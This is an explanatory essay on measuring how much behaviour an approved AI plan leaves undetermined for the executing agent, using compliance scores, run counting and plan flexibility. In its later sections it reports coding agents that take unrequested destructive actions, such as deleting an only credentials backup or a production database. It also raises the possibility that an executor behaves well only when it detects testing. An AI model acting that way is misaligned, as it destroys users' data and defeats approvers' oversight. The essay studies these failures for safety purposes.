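# Measuring how much behavior an approved AI plan leaves undetermined

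## What a plan settles and what it leaves to the executor

Many AI systems split a job into planning and doing. One system writes a plan describing the actions to take. The approver, a person or a checking program, reads the plan and accepts or rejects it before any action is taken, when changes are still easy to make. Another AI system, the executor, then carries out the accepted plan.

No written plan settles everything. "Delete the old files" doesn't specify which files count as old, so whoever carries out the instruction has to decide. Anyone who approves a plan also accepts some decisions that nobody has reviewed. There are several ways to measure how much a plan leaves undecided, and they can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

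Eric Drexler's open agency model is a safety proposal built on this arrangement. People give goals as prompts to several generative models, which return competing plans. Other models criticize the plans and help people choose among them. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, within a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors report what they observe to guide the next revision. Drexler allows that one very capable model could fill any or all of these roles. His everyday example is travel planning, where an AI system proposes itineraries, advises on the choice and makes the reservations. He contrasts the model with the older picture of a single powerful agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts.

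A lot of the safety in this model depends on the written plan. A single agent's plan may stay hidden inside it, but an open agency has to write its plans out because other components must act on them. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and attributes trustworthiness to the structure of tasks and governance, so that no single component has to be reliable. But if the accepted plan is only "deal with the old customer data", the critics have compared vague statements of intent, and the executor does the real planning on its own. The structure protects people only to the extent that the plan determines what the executor does, and neither essay offers a way to measure that extent.

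*Osprey* (2025) describes a framework for safety-critical control systems that writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and lets users approve, edit or reject individual steps. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design, treats a plan as a reviewable breakdown of an intent that permits no action without the necessary policy and authority decisions. Its sample plan has four steps: retrieve the case evidence, classify and summarize it, verify the citations, and deliver the result. A reviewer could approve this plan in seconds, but the executor would still decide which evidence to retrieve and how much of it to include in the summary.

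In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a planner produces an abstract plan, such as one city lookup, one date resolution and three weather forecasts. At each step, a language model then supplies the inputs for the next planned action, inserts supporting actions when an input is missing, or stops to ask the user or to report that the work can't be done. The abstract plan includes neither the inputs nor the inserted actions. Even a short instruction can leave a choice open. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval to send it.

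### Runs, plans and compliant sets

Measuring any of this takes some definitions. A run is one complete execution from start to finish, which one can write as an alternating sequence of what the executor observed and what it did:

$$o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_n, a_n$$

The history at step $t$, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, is everything the executor has observed and done before choosing $a_t$. A plan $P$ assigns each history a non-empty set $P(h_t)$ of allowed actions. Such a set always exists because stopping and asking for help count as actions. A run is compliant if every action $a_t$ is in $P(h_t)$, and the compliant set contains all compliant runs. Real plans are written in English, and two readers can disagree about which actions a sentence allows, but for now we assume that they agree.

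Computer scientists have used this definition for decades under other names. Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, define a protocol as a function from an agent's local state to a non-empty set of actions, and count a run as consistent with the protocol if following it could have generated that run. *Secure aggregation of distributed information* (2014), which studies how a team can share secrets in front of a spy, assigns a set of actions to each run so far and describes the result as a tree-like set of runs. Two neighbouring fields have their own versions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, wanted software that offers doctors several good treatments instead of just one. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, wanted machine controllers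 that have other options if one becomes unavailable.

Those last two make the allowed actions depend on the current state of the system, whereas the definition above makes them depend on the whole history. The history is the safer choice for approved plans. For example, "Email the team once" allows an email only if one hasn't already gone out. Armesto and Kolb give a harder case, in which a company lets the same employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbids anyone to do both in one workflow. Each step is allowed by itself, so the violation can be detected only from the history.

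The tree branches wherever the world can respond in more than one way and wherever the plan allows the executor more than one action. Only the second kind of branch matters here. A point where $P(h_t)$ contains more than one action is an open choice. Discretion means the choices the plan leaves to the executor once its observations are fixed.

### Three things that look like discretion

Seeing twenty different runs of the same plan doesn't by itself show that the plan is loose, because chance in the world also makes runs differ. Dräger and colleagues give an example in which a robot has to cross a map of four locations while another robot sometimes gets in its way. One strategy, going south and then east, fixes every move the robot makes and has an expected trip length of 3.5 moves. No actual trip can take 3.5 moves, so the length must vary between runs even though the controller has nothing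 to decide. A looser strategy gives the controller a choice by letting the robot start either south or east, and the expected length stays at or below 5 moves whatever the controller chooses.

Language models usually choose their actions partly by random sampling, so they can act differently in identical situations. This randomness counts as discretion because it comes from the executor and a more specific plan would remove it.

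An executor's failure to follow what a plan does specify is a separate problem with different remedies. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for web browsing, software repair and simulated household-style tasks, and gave each plan to a generic executor that works one step at a time. A rule-based checker then tested whether each run contained the plan's steps in the declared order, ignoring any extra actions in between. The headline result is that 22–45% of runs kept the plan's structure on three of the four benchmarks. The detailed results include a lower figure, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair, and a range of 42–68% on the fourth benchmark. Long plans were followed less often. For DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks, the share fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten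 steps.

None of this measures discretion, because a run that skips a required step lies outside the compliant set. Adding detail to the plan won't make that run compliant. The length figures are weak evidence that more detail could reduce compliance, though the longer plans may also have belonged to harder tasks. A different kind of executor, whose program forces the order of work, did enforce the structure.

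The reverse mistake is to blame the executor for a choice that the instructions left open. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and manages its tool calls). It used 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in six others that made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the constraints were unclear, the agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with the complete version, but their compliance fell by 73 points.

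A good part of those 73 points reflects discretion rather than disobedience, because Huang and colleagues scored every version against the constraints they had in mind, including the ones they had deleted from the instructions. If they removed a ban on opening certain files and the agent opened them, the agent broke no rule it had received. It chose one of several actions the instructions permitted, though the experimenters would have forbidden it. Whether the violations in the ambiguous versions also count as discretion is more debatable. Either way, the finished work gave little sign of a problem, and the researchers estimate that answering the agents' requests for clarification would have left most of the violations in place, so an approver can't rely on the executor to stop and ask.

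Finally, people confuse contingent instructions with discretion. Suppose a plan includes the instruction "If the internal store is full, use the outside one." Over a year, perhaps half the backups go inside and half go outside. A log of destinations would look just like that of an executor that flips a coin. But anyone who knows whether the store was full on a given day can work out where that day's backup went, so the instruction leaves nothing open even though it makes behavior vary. Halpern and Moses discuss an even simpler case, in which a sender on an unreliable line repeats a message until it receives an acknowledgment. The sender never has a choice, because the number of messages depends entirely on the line. If every message takes five rounds to arrive, for example, the sender transmits ten times.

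Discretion therefore has to be measured while holding fixed how the environment would respond to each possible action, such as which stores have room, what the database returns for each query, and whether the mail server is up. Any remaining difference between compliant runs then comes from the executor. Holding the observations themselves fixed is not enough, because they depend partly on what the executor does. For example, an executor could fill the internal store with temporary files and then follow the rule by sending the backup outside. The plan permitted it to create those files or do without them, but a comparison limited to runs with identical observations would miss that choice.

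A contingent instruction leaves more to the executor when its condition is vague. If the condition is "nearly full" instead of "full," the executor decides what "nearly" means. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also permits plans that the system generates incrementally. The later steps of such a plan don't exist when the approver accepts the earlier ones, so they are all left to the system's discretion unless the approver reviews them too.

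### A plan for deleting customer records

The measures are easiest to compare on a small invented example. A company wants to clear obsolete records out of its customer database, and a planning system proposes to back up the customer table, then delete the obsolete records, then email the team a notice.

The word "obsolete" could be read in three ways. It could mean closed accounts, which can be deleted without harming anyone. It could also include records that the database flags as duplicates, but some of those flags are mistaken, so this reading would wrongly delete 200 customers' records. Or it could mean every customer who hasn't bought anything in the past two years, which would wrongly delete 5,000 customers' records. The executor can also send the backup to an internal or outside store, and can choose among 1,000 acceptable wordings for the notice.

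Three versions of the plan differ in how many of these choices they leave open.

| Choice | Options | What the executor does in tests | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "obsolete" | closed accounts (0 wrongly deleted); flagged duplicates too (200); no recent purchase (5,000) | 98%; 2%; never | open | open | closed accounts only |
| Backup location | internal; outside | always internal | open | open | internal only |
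| Wording of the notice | 1,000 acceptable texts | each equally often | open | one fixed text | open |

Plan C settles which records are removed and lets the executor write any polite notice. Plan B is longer and looks more careful at a glance because it includes the full text of the email, but the email's wording hardly matters, and Plan B leaves the choice of records open.

The example assumes that the table is the same in every run and that both stores always have room, so every difference between runs comes from the executor. It also assumes that the executor never skips a step or changes the order. All three readings count as compliant wherever the plan leaves the word undefined. The company might be able to restore the lost records from the backup if somebody noticed in time, but the example counts wrong deletions when the run ends.

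### Four tests for any measure

A measure scores how much a plan leaves to the executor. An approver could reasonably expect four things of it.

1. The restriction test: adding a restriction to a plan never raises its score.
2. The harmless-variety test: options that the approver doesn't care about hardly move the score.
3. The disaster test: a single disastrous option does move it.
4. The trust test: the approver can compute the score without trusting the executor.

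The restriction test relies on set inclusion. If every run that complies with one plan also complies with another, the first plan can't leave more open than the second. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) describes the same comparison for controllers, where one is more permissive than another if its possible plays include all of the other's. Armesto and Kolb prove a version for a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an institution authorizes in advance. They show that making the rules logically stricter never enlarges the envelope, but note that this result does not hold for revisions that add new tools or actions. Amending Plan A with "the archive server is also fine" adds a permission, so the score may go up.

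By this test, Plan A must score at least as high as Plans B and C. Plan B permits the reading that deletes 5,000 customers, which C rules out, while C permits 999 notices that B rules out. Neither compliant set contains the other, so the test doesn't rank B against C. Most real choices between plans will be like this, because two drafts rarely differ only by an extra restriction.

To pass both the harmless-variety test and the disaster test, a measure has to take outcomes into account, meaning the state of the world after the run in the terms the approver cares about. Suppose an email plan leaves open only which of three wordings to use, and a deletion plan leaves open only which of the three readings of "obsolete" to apply. The email plan should score low under the harmless-variety test, and the deletion plan should score high under the disaster test. But if the executor picks among the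 options with the same frequencies in both cases, a measure based only on the number of options and how often the executor picks each one would give both plans the same score, so it would fail at least one of the tests.

Somebody then has to supply those terms. Dräger and colleagues use weights: their method gives a controller design a penalty for each action it forbids, and the designer sets a larger penalty where losing the action would matter more. They are trying to keep as many options as possible, while an approver wants to limit them, but the same weighting could serve either goal. They also warn that such penalties are mainly useful for comparing designs and that the number may not mean anything by itself. An approver who wants to know whether Plan A is too loose, and not just looser than another plan, will need a score in meaningful units, such as the number of customers wrongly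 deleted.

The case for the trust test comes from the open agency model. If safety is supposed to come from the structure and not from the reliability of each component, a score that assumes a reliable executor reintroduces the dependence on reliability. Milani Fard and Pineau show that a score can do without this assumption. To value a set of suggested treatments, they suppose that the doctor will always pick the worst one and work out how the patient fares on average. The resulting guarantee holds whichever suggestion the doctor picks. They use the worst case not out of distrust but because they can't know in advance which option a doctor will prefer, and an approver is in much the same position.

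A 98% rate of harmless behavior in testing is some reason to trust an executor, as a good record is for a contractor, but it describes only one executor in one setting. Huang and colleagues found that a system's advantage under complete instructions need not persist once the instructions have gaps, and that the same change of harness could help one model while hurting another. The 98% may therefore not apply to a new version of the executor. A behavior that never appears in testing may also still occur in real work. If an executor took the 5,000-customer reading one time in a hundred, a test of 300 runs would miss it completely about one time in twenty. An executor that can tell a test from real work could also behave well in every test run.

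When a plan passes the trust test, the approver still has to trust the model of how the world responds to each action and the completeness of the list of options, because the worst-case calculation needs both. If the executor, or a close copy of it, draws up the list of things "obsolete" might mean, the approver is still trusting the executor.

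## Deciding which runs follow the plan

The definition of a compliant run assumes that all readers agree on which actions a sentence allows, but readers of plans in ordinary English often disagree. This affects every measure, because even a small change in which runs count as compliant can change their number, their entropy, and the worst result among them. So someone has to decide how to interpret vague words, how to treat actions the plan doesn't mention, and how closely an action has to match a step.

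### Vague words

Suppose three managers read Plan A, and each takes "obsolete" in a different one of its three senses. Each thinks the plan settles which records will be removed, so each would count only a third of the runs that the plan permits if all three senses are acceptable. If we ask only one reader, even a careful one, we will therefore underestimate how much the plan leaves open.

A safer boundary takes in every run that some reasonable reader would accept. If $C_r$ is the compliant set according to reader $r$, the approver should score

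$$C = \bigcup_r C_r$$

because the executor might adopt any of those readings, and nobody knows in advance which. This boundary is also fair to the executor, since a run that fits a reasonable reading of the instructions is hard to call disobedience. The weakness is that "reasonable" now has to do the work. Somebody still has to rule out the reader who thinks "obsolete" covers every customer whose name begins with K, and there will be closer cases than that one.

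People disagree about compliance even when the plans are simple. Oota and colleagues had two annotators independently judge whether each of 100 runs of simulated household tasks had kept to the declared plan. The annotators agreed on 71. Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.35, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55 agreements. The researchers' rule-based checker agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (κ of 0.31 and 0.34). The researchers take this as support for the checker, and it does suggest that the checker is no worse than a person. But because the annotators disagreed so often, many of these runs have no reliable verdict to check against.

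One of their printed examples shows how such disagreements could arise. The plan was to look around for a pillow, take it, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. The executor went to the sofa first, then to an armchair, where it tried to take both pillows at once. That apparently failed, because it delivered one pillow and then went back for the other. No action in the log is clearly a "look around", and the attempt to take both pillows breaks the planned order if attempts count. Whether this run passes could therefore depend on how strictly the reader applies the plan.

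### Actions that appear nowhere in the plan

Plan C has three steps: a backup, a deletion and a notice. It doesn't specify whether the executor may also check the size of the table first, or export a copy to a spreadsheet. Process mining, which compares logs of how work happened with models of how it should happen, has terms for the two possible answers. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) distinguishes "closed" models, which forbid whatever they don't specify, from "open" models, which allow anything that breaks no stated rule. Its example of an open model is Declare, a language for writing constraints such as "B may occur only if A has occurred before". *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) extends the open reading to step-by-step procedures by having the checker ignore every activity that the procedure doesn't cover and test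 only whether the rest match it.

The choice has a huge effect on the size of the compliant set. Suppose the deletion plan fixed all three of its choices, so that each step was one particular action. Suppose also that the executor has ten actions available: the three in the plan, five that only read data, and two others that change something. Counting runs of at most five actions gives:

| What the executor may add to the three steps | Compliant runs |
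|---|---|
| Nothing (closed) | 1 |
| Actions that only read data | 271 |
| Anything (open) | 894 |

The open figure comes from a general formula. If a plan declares $k$ steps and the executor has $m$ actions, the number of runs of length $n$ that contain the steps in order is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(m-1)^{\,n-j}$$

With three steps and ten possible actions, this gives 1 run of length three, 37 of length four, 856 of length five and about 702 million of length ten.

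Many of the extra runs that the open reading allows only add harmless look-ups, but some do damage. Plan C limits the deletion to closed accounts, so on the closed reading no compliant run deletes anyone wrongly. On the open reading, an executor could delete the closed accounts and then run a second deletion on everyone who hasn't bought anything lately. Plan C doesn't forbid the second deletion, unless the approver reads a ban into its definition of "obsolete". Its main advantage over Plan B therefore depends on a rule that neither plan states, about whether an executor may take actions the plan doesn't mention. The comparison of Plans A, B and C uses the closed reading, on which a compliant run takes the three actions in order and does nothing else.

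The closed reading is too strict to use outside toy examples. In another of Oota and colleagues' runs, the plan was to take a tomato to the microwave, heat it and throw it away. The executor opened and closed the microwave several times and checked what it was carrying, none of which was in the plan. If every such action broke the plan, the compliant set would contain almost nothing an executor could really do.

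Their checker therefore accepts extra actions between the declared steps. It discards text that doesn't describe an action and matches the remaining steps to executed actions by intent and target. Even on this open reading, pass rates ranged from only 12.1% to 67.9% across models and benchmarks. In the breakdown by type of plan, those that split a goal into subgoals had pass rates of 0.8% to 22.6%, though these plans were also longer. Plans that listed competing strategies passed even less often, at 0.0% to 6.7%, but most of those figures come from only a few runs, and a test of order doesn't suit a plan made of alternatives. A closed reading couldn't raise any of these figures, because every run that complies with it also complies with the open one.

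There is a sensible middle course, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an action $op$ as overeager if it lies outside the set $A$ that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, and also does one of two things:

$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

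An unrequested action fails the test if it changes the state of the system or reads from any place on a list of sensitive locations drawn up in advance, such as stored login keys. Checking a table's size therefore passes, while deleting the table fails. The list is needed because reading a password file can be harmful even though it changes nothing.

### Discretion and out-of-scope actions

Qu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a casual request to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only backup of the production system's credentials. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding agents in the illustration destroyed the credentials backup, including Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which deleted all five files. The researchers also cite real losses,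 including a 2026 migration in which a coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it.

A run that includes an out-of-scope action falls outside the compliant set, as does a run that skips a step. Preventing out-of-scope actions requires tighter permissions or an executor that stops to ask. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing.

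It isn't always obvious whether an action is out of scope or a use of discretion. Qu and colleagues count the deleted backup as a violation because authorization can be implicit, and a sensible person wouldn't take "tidy up" as permission to destroy the only copy of a password. That seems right as a judgment of the agent. But the request didn't rule out deleting the file, so on an open reading the deletion was one of the executor's options.

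An experiment in the same paper suggests that unclear scope causes some of these actions. It used 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user consented to. In Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, removing the statement raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%. With two other models, the share rose from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%. Without the statement, the agents may have found the boundary unclear, or they may have understood it and given it too little weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The effect was also much smaller in the larger benchmark, where the wording and the files varied as well. For GLM-4.6 it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6, so one sentence about scope is unlikely to solve the problem.

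### Scoring a run phase by phase

Which runs count as following the plan also depends on how finely a checker matches actions to steps. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software, and matched its actions to a plan with only four phases. The agent should navigate (find and read the relevant files), reproduce (write a test that fails because of the bug), patch (edit the code) and validate (test the repair). Software labels each action with its phase, and the score has three parts.

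Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $L$ the set of phases that appear in the run. Plan phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that the run covers:

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap L|}{|\Phi|}$$

Plan order compliance looks at the step $i_k$ at which each phase first occurs, and finds the largest group of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order (LIS stands for the length of the longest increasing subsequence):

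$$POC = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}$$

Plan phase fidelity falls when the run contains phases from outside the plan:

$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup L|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 writing tests, read the relevant files only in steps 5 to 7, edited the code at step 8 and began validating at step 10. All four phases appear, so $PPC = 1$. Listed in the planned order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which includes three of the four phases, so $POC = 3/4$. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so $PPF = 1$. The overall score is $(3/4)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$, although the patch didn't fix the bug.

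An agent that wrote its tests before looking at the code scored 0.91, the lowest score that disorder alone can produce. The labelling rule counts a new test as reproduction if it comes before the first edit and as validation if it comes after, so reproduction always precedes the patch, validation always follows it, and only navigation can be out of place. A run that covers all four phases therefore gets at least 3/4 for order. If the researchers applied the same rule to the version of the plan that puts reproduction after the patch, no run could have complied with it perfectly.

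Skipping phases lowers the score more. Another run in the paper went straight from navigation to a patch and then submitted it. Its coverage is 1/2, and its order score is also 1/2 because a missing phase can't be in order. The overall score is about 0.63.

A different formula would score the same runs differently. Alignment, the standard technique in process mining, matches the actions in a log to the steps of a model with the smallest total penalty for mismatches. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) calls an action with no counterpart in the model a "log move" and a model step with no counterpart in the log a "model move". Each move has a penalty, and the score is 1 minus the total penalty of the best alignment divided by that of the worst. If the out-of-order run is reduced to one action per phase and every move has a penalty of 1, the best alignment needs one log move and one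 model move, while the worst has eight moves, so the score is 0.75 instead of 0.91. The penalty for log moves also reflects how the plan's silence is read. If it is zero, extra actions don't lower the score, as on the open reading, and if it is high, the model is nearly closed.

Coarse phases make labelling easier. Two of the paper's authors labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the software's labels, and agreement among the three sets was almost perfect (Fleiss' κ, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.99). This isn't quite comparable with the 0.35 from the household tasks, because the sample contained only first occurrences of the four planned phases and so left out the awkward actions that belong to no phase.

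### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent tried to fix real bugs, with four models and eight versions of the plan. Most of the analysis uses 497 bugs from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan in the prompt | Effect on bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models; a small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a large one for DeepSeek-R1 |
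| No reproduction phase | Fewer, notably for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| No validation phase | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost no change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
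| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four models |

The researchers conclude that a poor, incomplete plan is worse than no plan. An agent with no plan falls back on the habits it learned in training, which usually include something like the standard workflow. When an otherwise complete plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and fixed fewer of them than they did with no plan.

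Adding phases, even sensible ones, could also lower success. Running the existing tests first seems to have distracted DeepSeek-V3 with long output about its test environment. The standard plan also sometimes prevented fixes. Without any plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Those failures often happened because the required reproduction test was wrong and the agent kept trying to satisfy it. Some of the gains were luck, and only 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers excluded bugs whose results changed between repeated runs. After the same correction, DeepSeek-V3's gain from reordering disappeared (38.3% against 38%).

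DeepSeek-R1's results should be treated separately because it produced malformed tool calls in 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase and 413 with the added summary. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the plans. Compliance fell by 13% on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but that check covered only 31 bugs.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that failed, by a statistically significant margin. The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely in failed runs because it tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones, but this difference was not significant either. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use compliance as a monitoring signal rather than try to maximize it.

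### What a compliance score leaves out

A run can score a perfect 1 even when the executor makes all the important decisions. In Liu and colleagues' plan, any edit to the application's code counts as "patch", so the score doesn't depend on which file the executor changes, how it changes it, or whether it repairs the cause of the bug or hides the symptom. The problem is worse in the customer-record example, where scoring by phases makes Plans A, B and C identical because each consists of backup, delete and notify. A run that deletes 5,000 customers by mistake scores 1 under all three plans, even though Plan C rules out the reading that leads to this mistake.

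A perfect score doesn't show that the plan caused the behavior. Devstral-small went through the four standard phases in order in most of its runs with no plan in its prompt, though with some other activity in between.

An approver learns more from low scores. If a run skips a phase or does things in the wrong order, and the labels are right, the executor departed from its instructions. A low fidelity score is harder to interpret, because it depends on whether the plan forbids steps it leaves out. When Liu and colleagues deleted reproduction from the plan, Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs. Its successful runs covered every remaining phase in perfect order but scored 0.53 for fidelity, which lowered the overall score to 0.80. The shortened plan omitted reproduction but didn't forbid it, so on an open reading the agent did nothing wrong.

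Process mining addresses this by using two measures instead of a single compliance score. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) defines recall, or fitness, by how much of the observed behavior fits the model. Precision is lower the more unobserved behavior the model allows. The literature review *Conformance checking* (2020) identifies fitness as the measure practitioners use most. Yet a "flower model", which permits any activity at any time, fits every log perfectly. In a worked example in *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021), the flower model and a model that suits the process both get a fitness of 1, but the flower model's precision is 0.25 and the other model's is 0.57. A plan that reads "do whatever is necessary" is like a flower model because no executor could disobey it.

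Precision comes closer to measuring discretion than any compliance score does. The reading that deletes 5,000 customers would lower Plan A's precision, because the executor never chose it in testing. But precision depends on the log as well as the plan. If the executor started using all three readings of "obsolete", Plan A's precision would rise, even though the plan would leave as much open as before.

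## Counting the runs a plan allows

The simplest way to measure how much a plan leaves to the executor is to count the compliant runs. In the customer-record example, no choice changes the options for any other, so the count is the product of the number of options for each choice. Plan A has three possible readings of "obsolete", two possible backup stores and 1,000 possible notices, which makes 6,000 runs.

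Counts like this grow quickly, so it helps to take the logarithm. If $C$ is the compliant set, its size in bits is $\log_2 |C|$. One extra bit means twice as many runs. The number of bits is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions an approver would have to answer to narrow the plan to a single run.

| Plan | Compliant runs | Size in bits | Most customers wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 × 1,000 = 6,000 | 12.55 | 5,000 |
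| B | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 2.58 | 5,000 |
| C | 1 × 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 9.97 | 0 |

Plan C is far looser than Plan B by this measure, with 167 times as many runs, but the executor can wrongly delete 5,000 customers' records under Plan B and none under Plan C. The logarithm helps to show why the count is misleading, because it turns the product into a sum. In Plan A, the meaning of "obsolete" contributes 1.58 bits, the backup location 1 bit and the wording of the notice 9.97 bits, so almost four-fifths of the score comes from wording that nobody cares about.

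Set size therefore fails the harmless-variety test badly, and it also fails the disaster test. Suppose a plan allows only the two milder readings of "obsolete", and the company then amends it to allow the third. The count rises by half, or 0.58 bits. Allowing 1,500 notices instead of 1,000 would raise it by the same proportion.

The measure does pass the other two tests. A restriction can only remove runs, so it never raises the count, and the approver doesn't need to know which options the executor prefers.

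### What counts as a different run

The figure of 1,000 notices is also fairly arbitrary. If there were a million acceptable texts, Plan C's score would double to 19.93 bits, even though the stakes would be the same.

An approver could count all polite notices as the same action. Plans A and B would then allow 6 runs each and Plan C would allow 1, which removes the reversal. But merging runs this way can also hide a danger. If the approver instead counts every deletion as the same action, Plan A allows 2,000 runs, Plan B allows 2 and Plan C allows 1,000, and the count no longer includes the choice that could lose the company 5,000 customers. The count can't show which differences between runs matter, so the approver has to decide that before merging them.

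Because discretion has to be measured with the world's responses held fixed, the approver needs a separate count for each environment $e$, meaning one full specification of those responses. Let $N(h)$ be the number of ways to finish a run from the history $h$. Then

$$N(h) = \sum_{a \in P(h)} N\big(h, a, o_e(h,a)\big)$$

where $o_e(h,a)$ is what the executor would observe next, and $N = 1$ for a finished run. An approver who doesn't know which environment the executor will face can take the largest count among them.

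This formula also covers choices that affect one another. If the executor had to pick one of four regions whenever it used the outside store, there would be 1 + 4 = 5 ways to store the backup, and Plan A would allow 15,000 runs.

### The order of the steps

These counts assume that the executor backs up, deletes and notifies in that order, but many plans leave some of the order open. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds plans from formal descriptions of actions, call these partial-order plans. A partial-order plan consists of steps and constraints of the form "this step before that one", and the executor may use any order that satisfies the constraints.

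These plans follow the principle of least commitment, which means that a planner fixes the order of two steps only when it has to (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026, *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*). It has to when one step produces or destroys something the other needs. In the deletion plan, the backup needs the records to be in the table and the deletion removes them, so the backup must come first. The notice needs nothing from either step, unless it announces that the deletion is finished.

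Planning researchers score this freedom with a number called flex, the share of step pairs that the plan leaves unordered. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, give the formula for a plan with $n$ steps:

$$\text{flex} = 1 - \frac{|\prec|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $|\prec|$ is the number of ordered pairs, including pairs whose order follows from other constraints. In the strict version of the deletion plan, all three pairs have a fixed order and flex is 0. If the executor may send the notice at any time, only the backup and the deletion have a fixed order, and flex rises to 2/3.

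The notice can then go first, in the middle or last, which triples the number of runs. Plan A now allows 18,000 runs, Plan B 18 and Plan C 3,000. Each score rises by 1.58 bits, the same amount that the choice of what "obsolete" means adds to Plan A's score. Set size therefore gives the choice of when to send an email the same weight as the choice of whose records to delete.

Flex has a similar problem. Suppose instead that the notice must come last but the backup and the deletion may come in either order. That plan has a flex of 1/3, half the score of the plan with the free notice, but it lets the executor delete the records before backing up the table, so the backup would not contain them.

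Nor does flex determine how many orders a plan allows. Each of these plans has four steps, and each fixes the order of three of the six pairs:

| Constraints | Flex | Allowed orders |
|---|---|---|
| a before b, b before c; d at any time | 1/2 | 4 |
| a before c; b before c and d | 1/2 | 5 |
| a before b, c and d | 1/2 | 6 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Noor and Siddiqui describe a plan in which a lift takes one passenger from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from floor 1 to floor 2. The plan has nine steps in a fixed order, so its flex is 0. They then group the steps into two blocks, one per passenger, and let either block go first. That leaves 16 of the 36 pairs of steps unordered, for a flex of 0.44. But if the lift has to finish one block before starting the other, the plan allows only two orders.

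With a second lift for the second passenger, the plan has eight steps, in independent chains of five and three. Flex rises to 0.54, and if the two lifts can move at the same time, there are 56 possible orders. One of the first lift's moves is now unnecessary. Removing it leaves chains of four and three, with 12 of 21 pairs unordered, so flex rises again to 0.57, although the paper prints 0.75. The number of possible orders falls to 35 because there are fewer steps to order.

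A big practical advantage of flex is that anyone can compute it by counting pairs. Counting the allowed orders exactly is very hard for large plans, although good methods exist for estimating the number.

#### Why planners want more of it

Planning researchers consider a high flex score desirable. A plan with few ordering constraints lets an agent postpone decisions until it knows more, do several steps at once, and rearrange the remaining steps when something unexpected happens or a step takes longer than planned. A good deal of research goes into loosening plans that are too strict.

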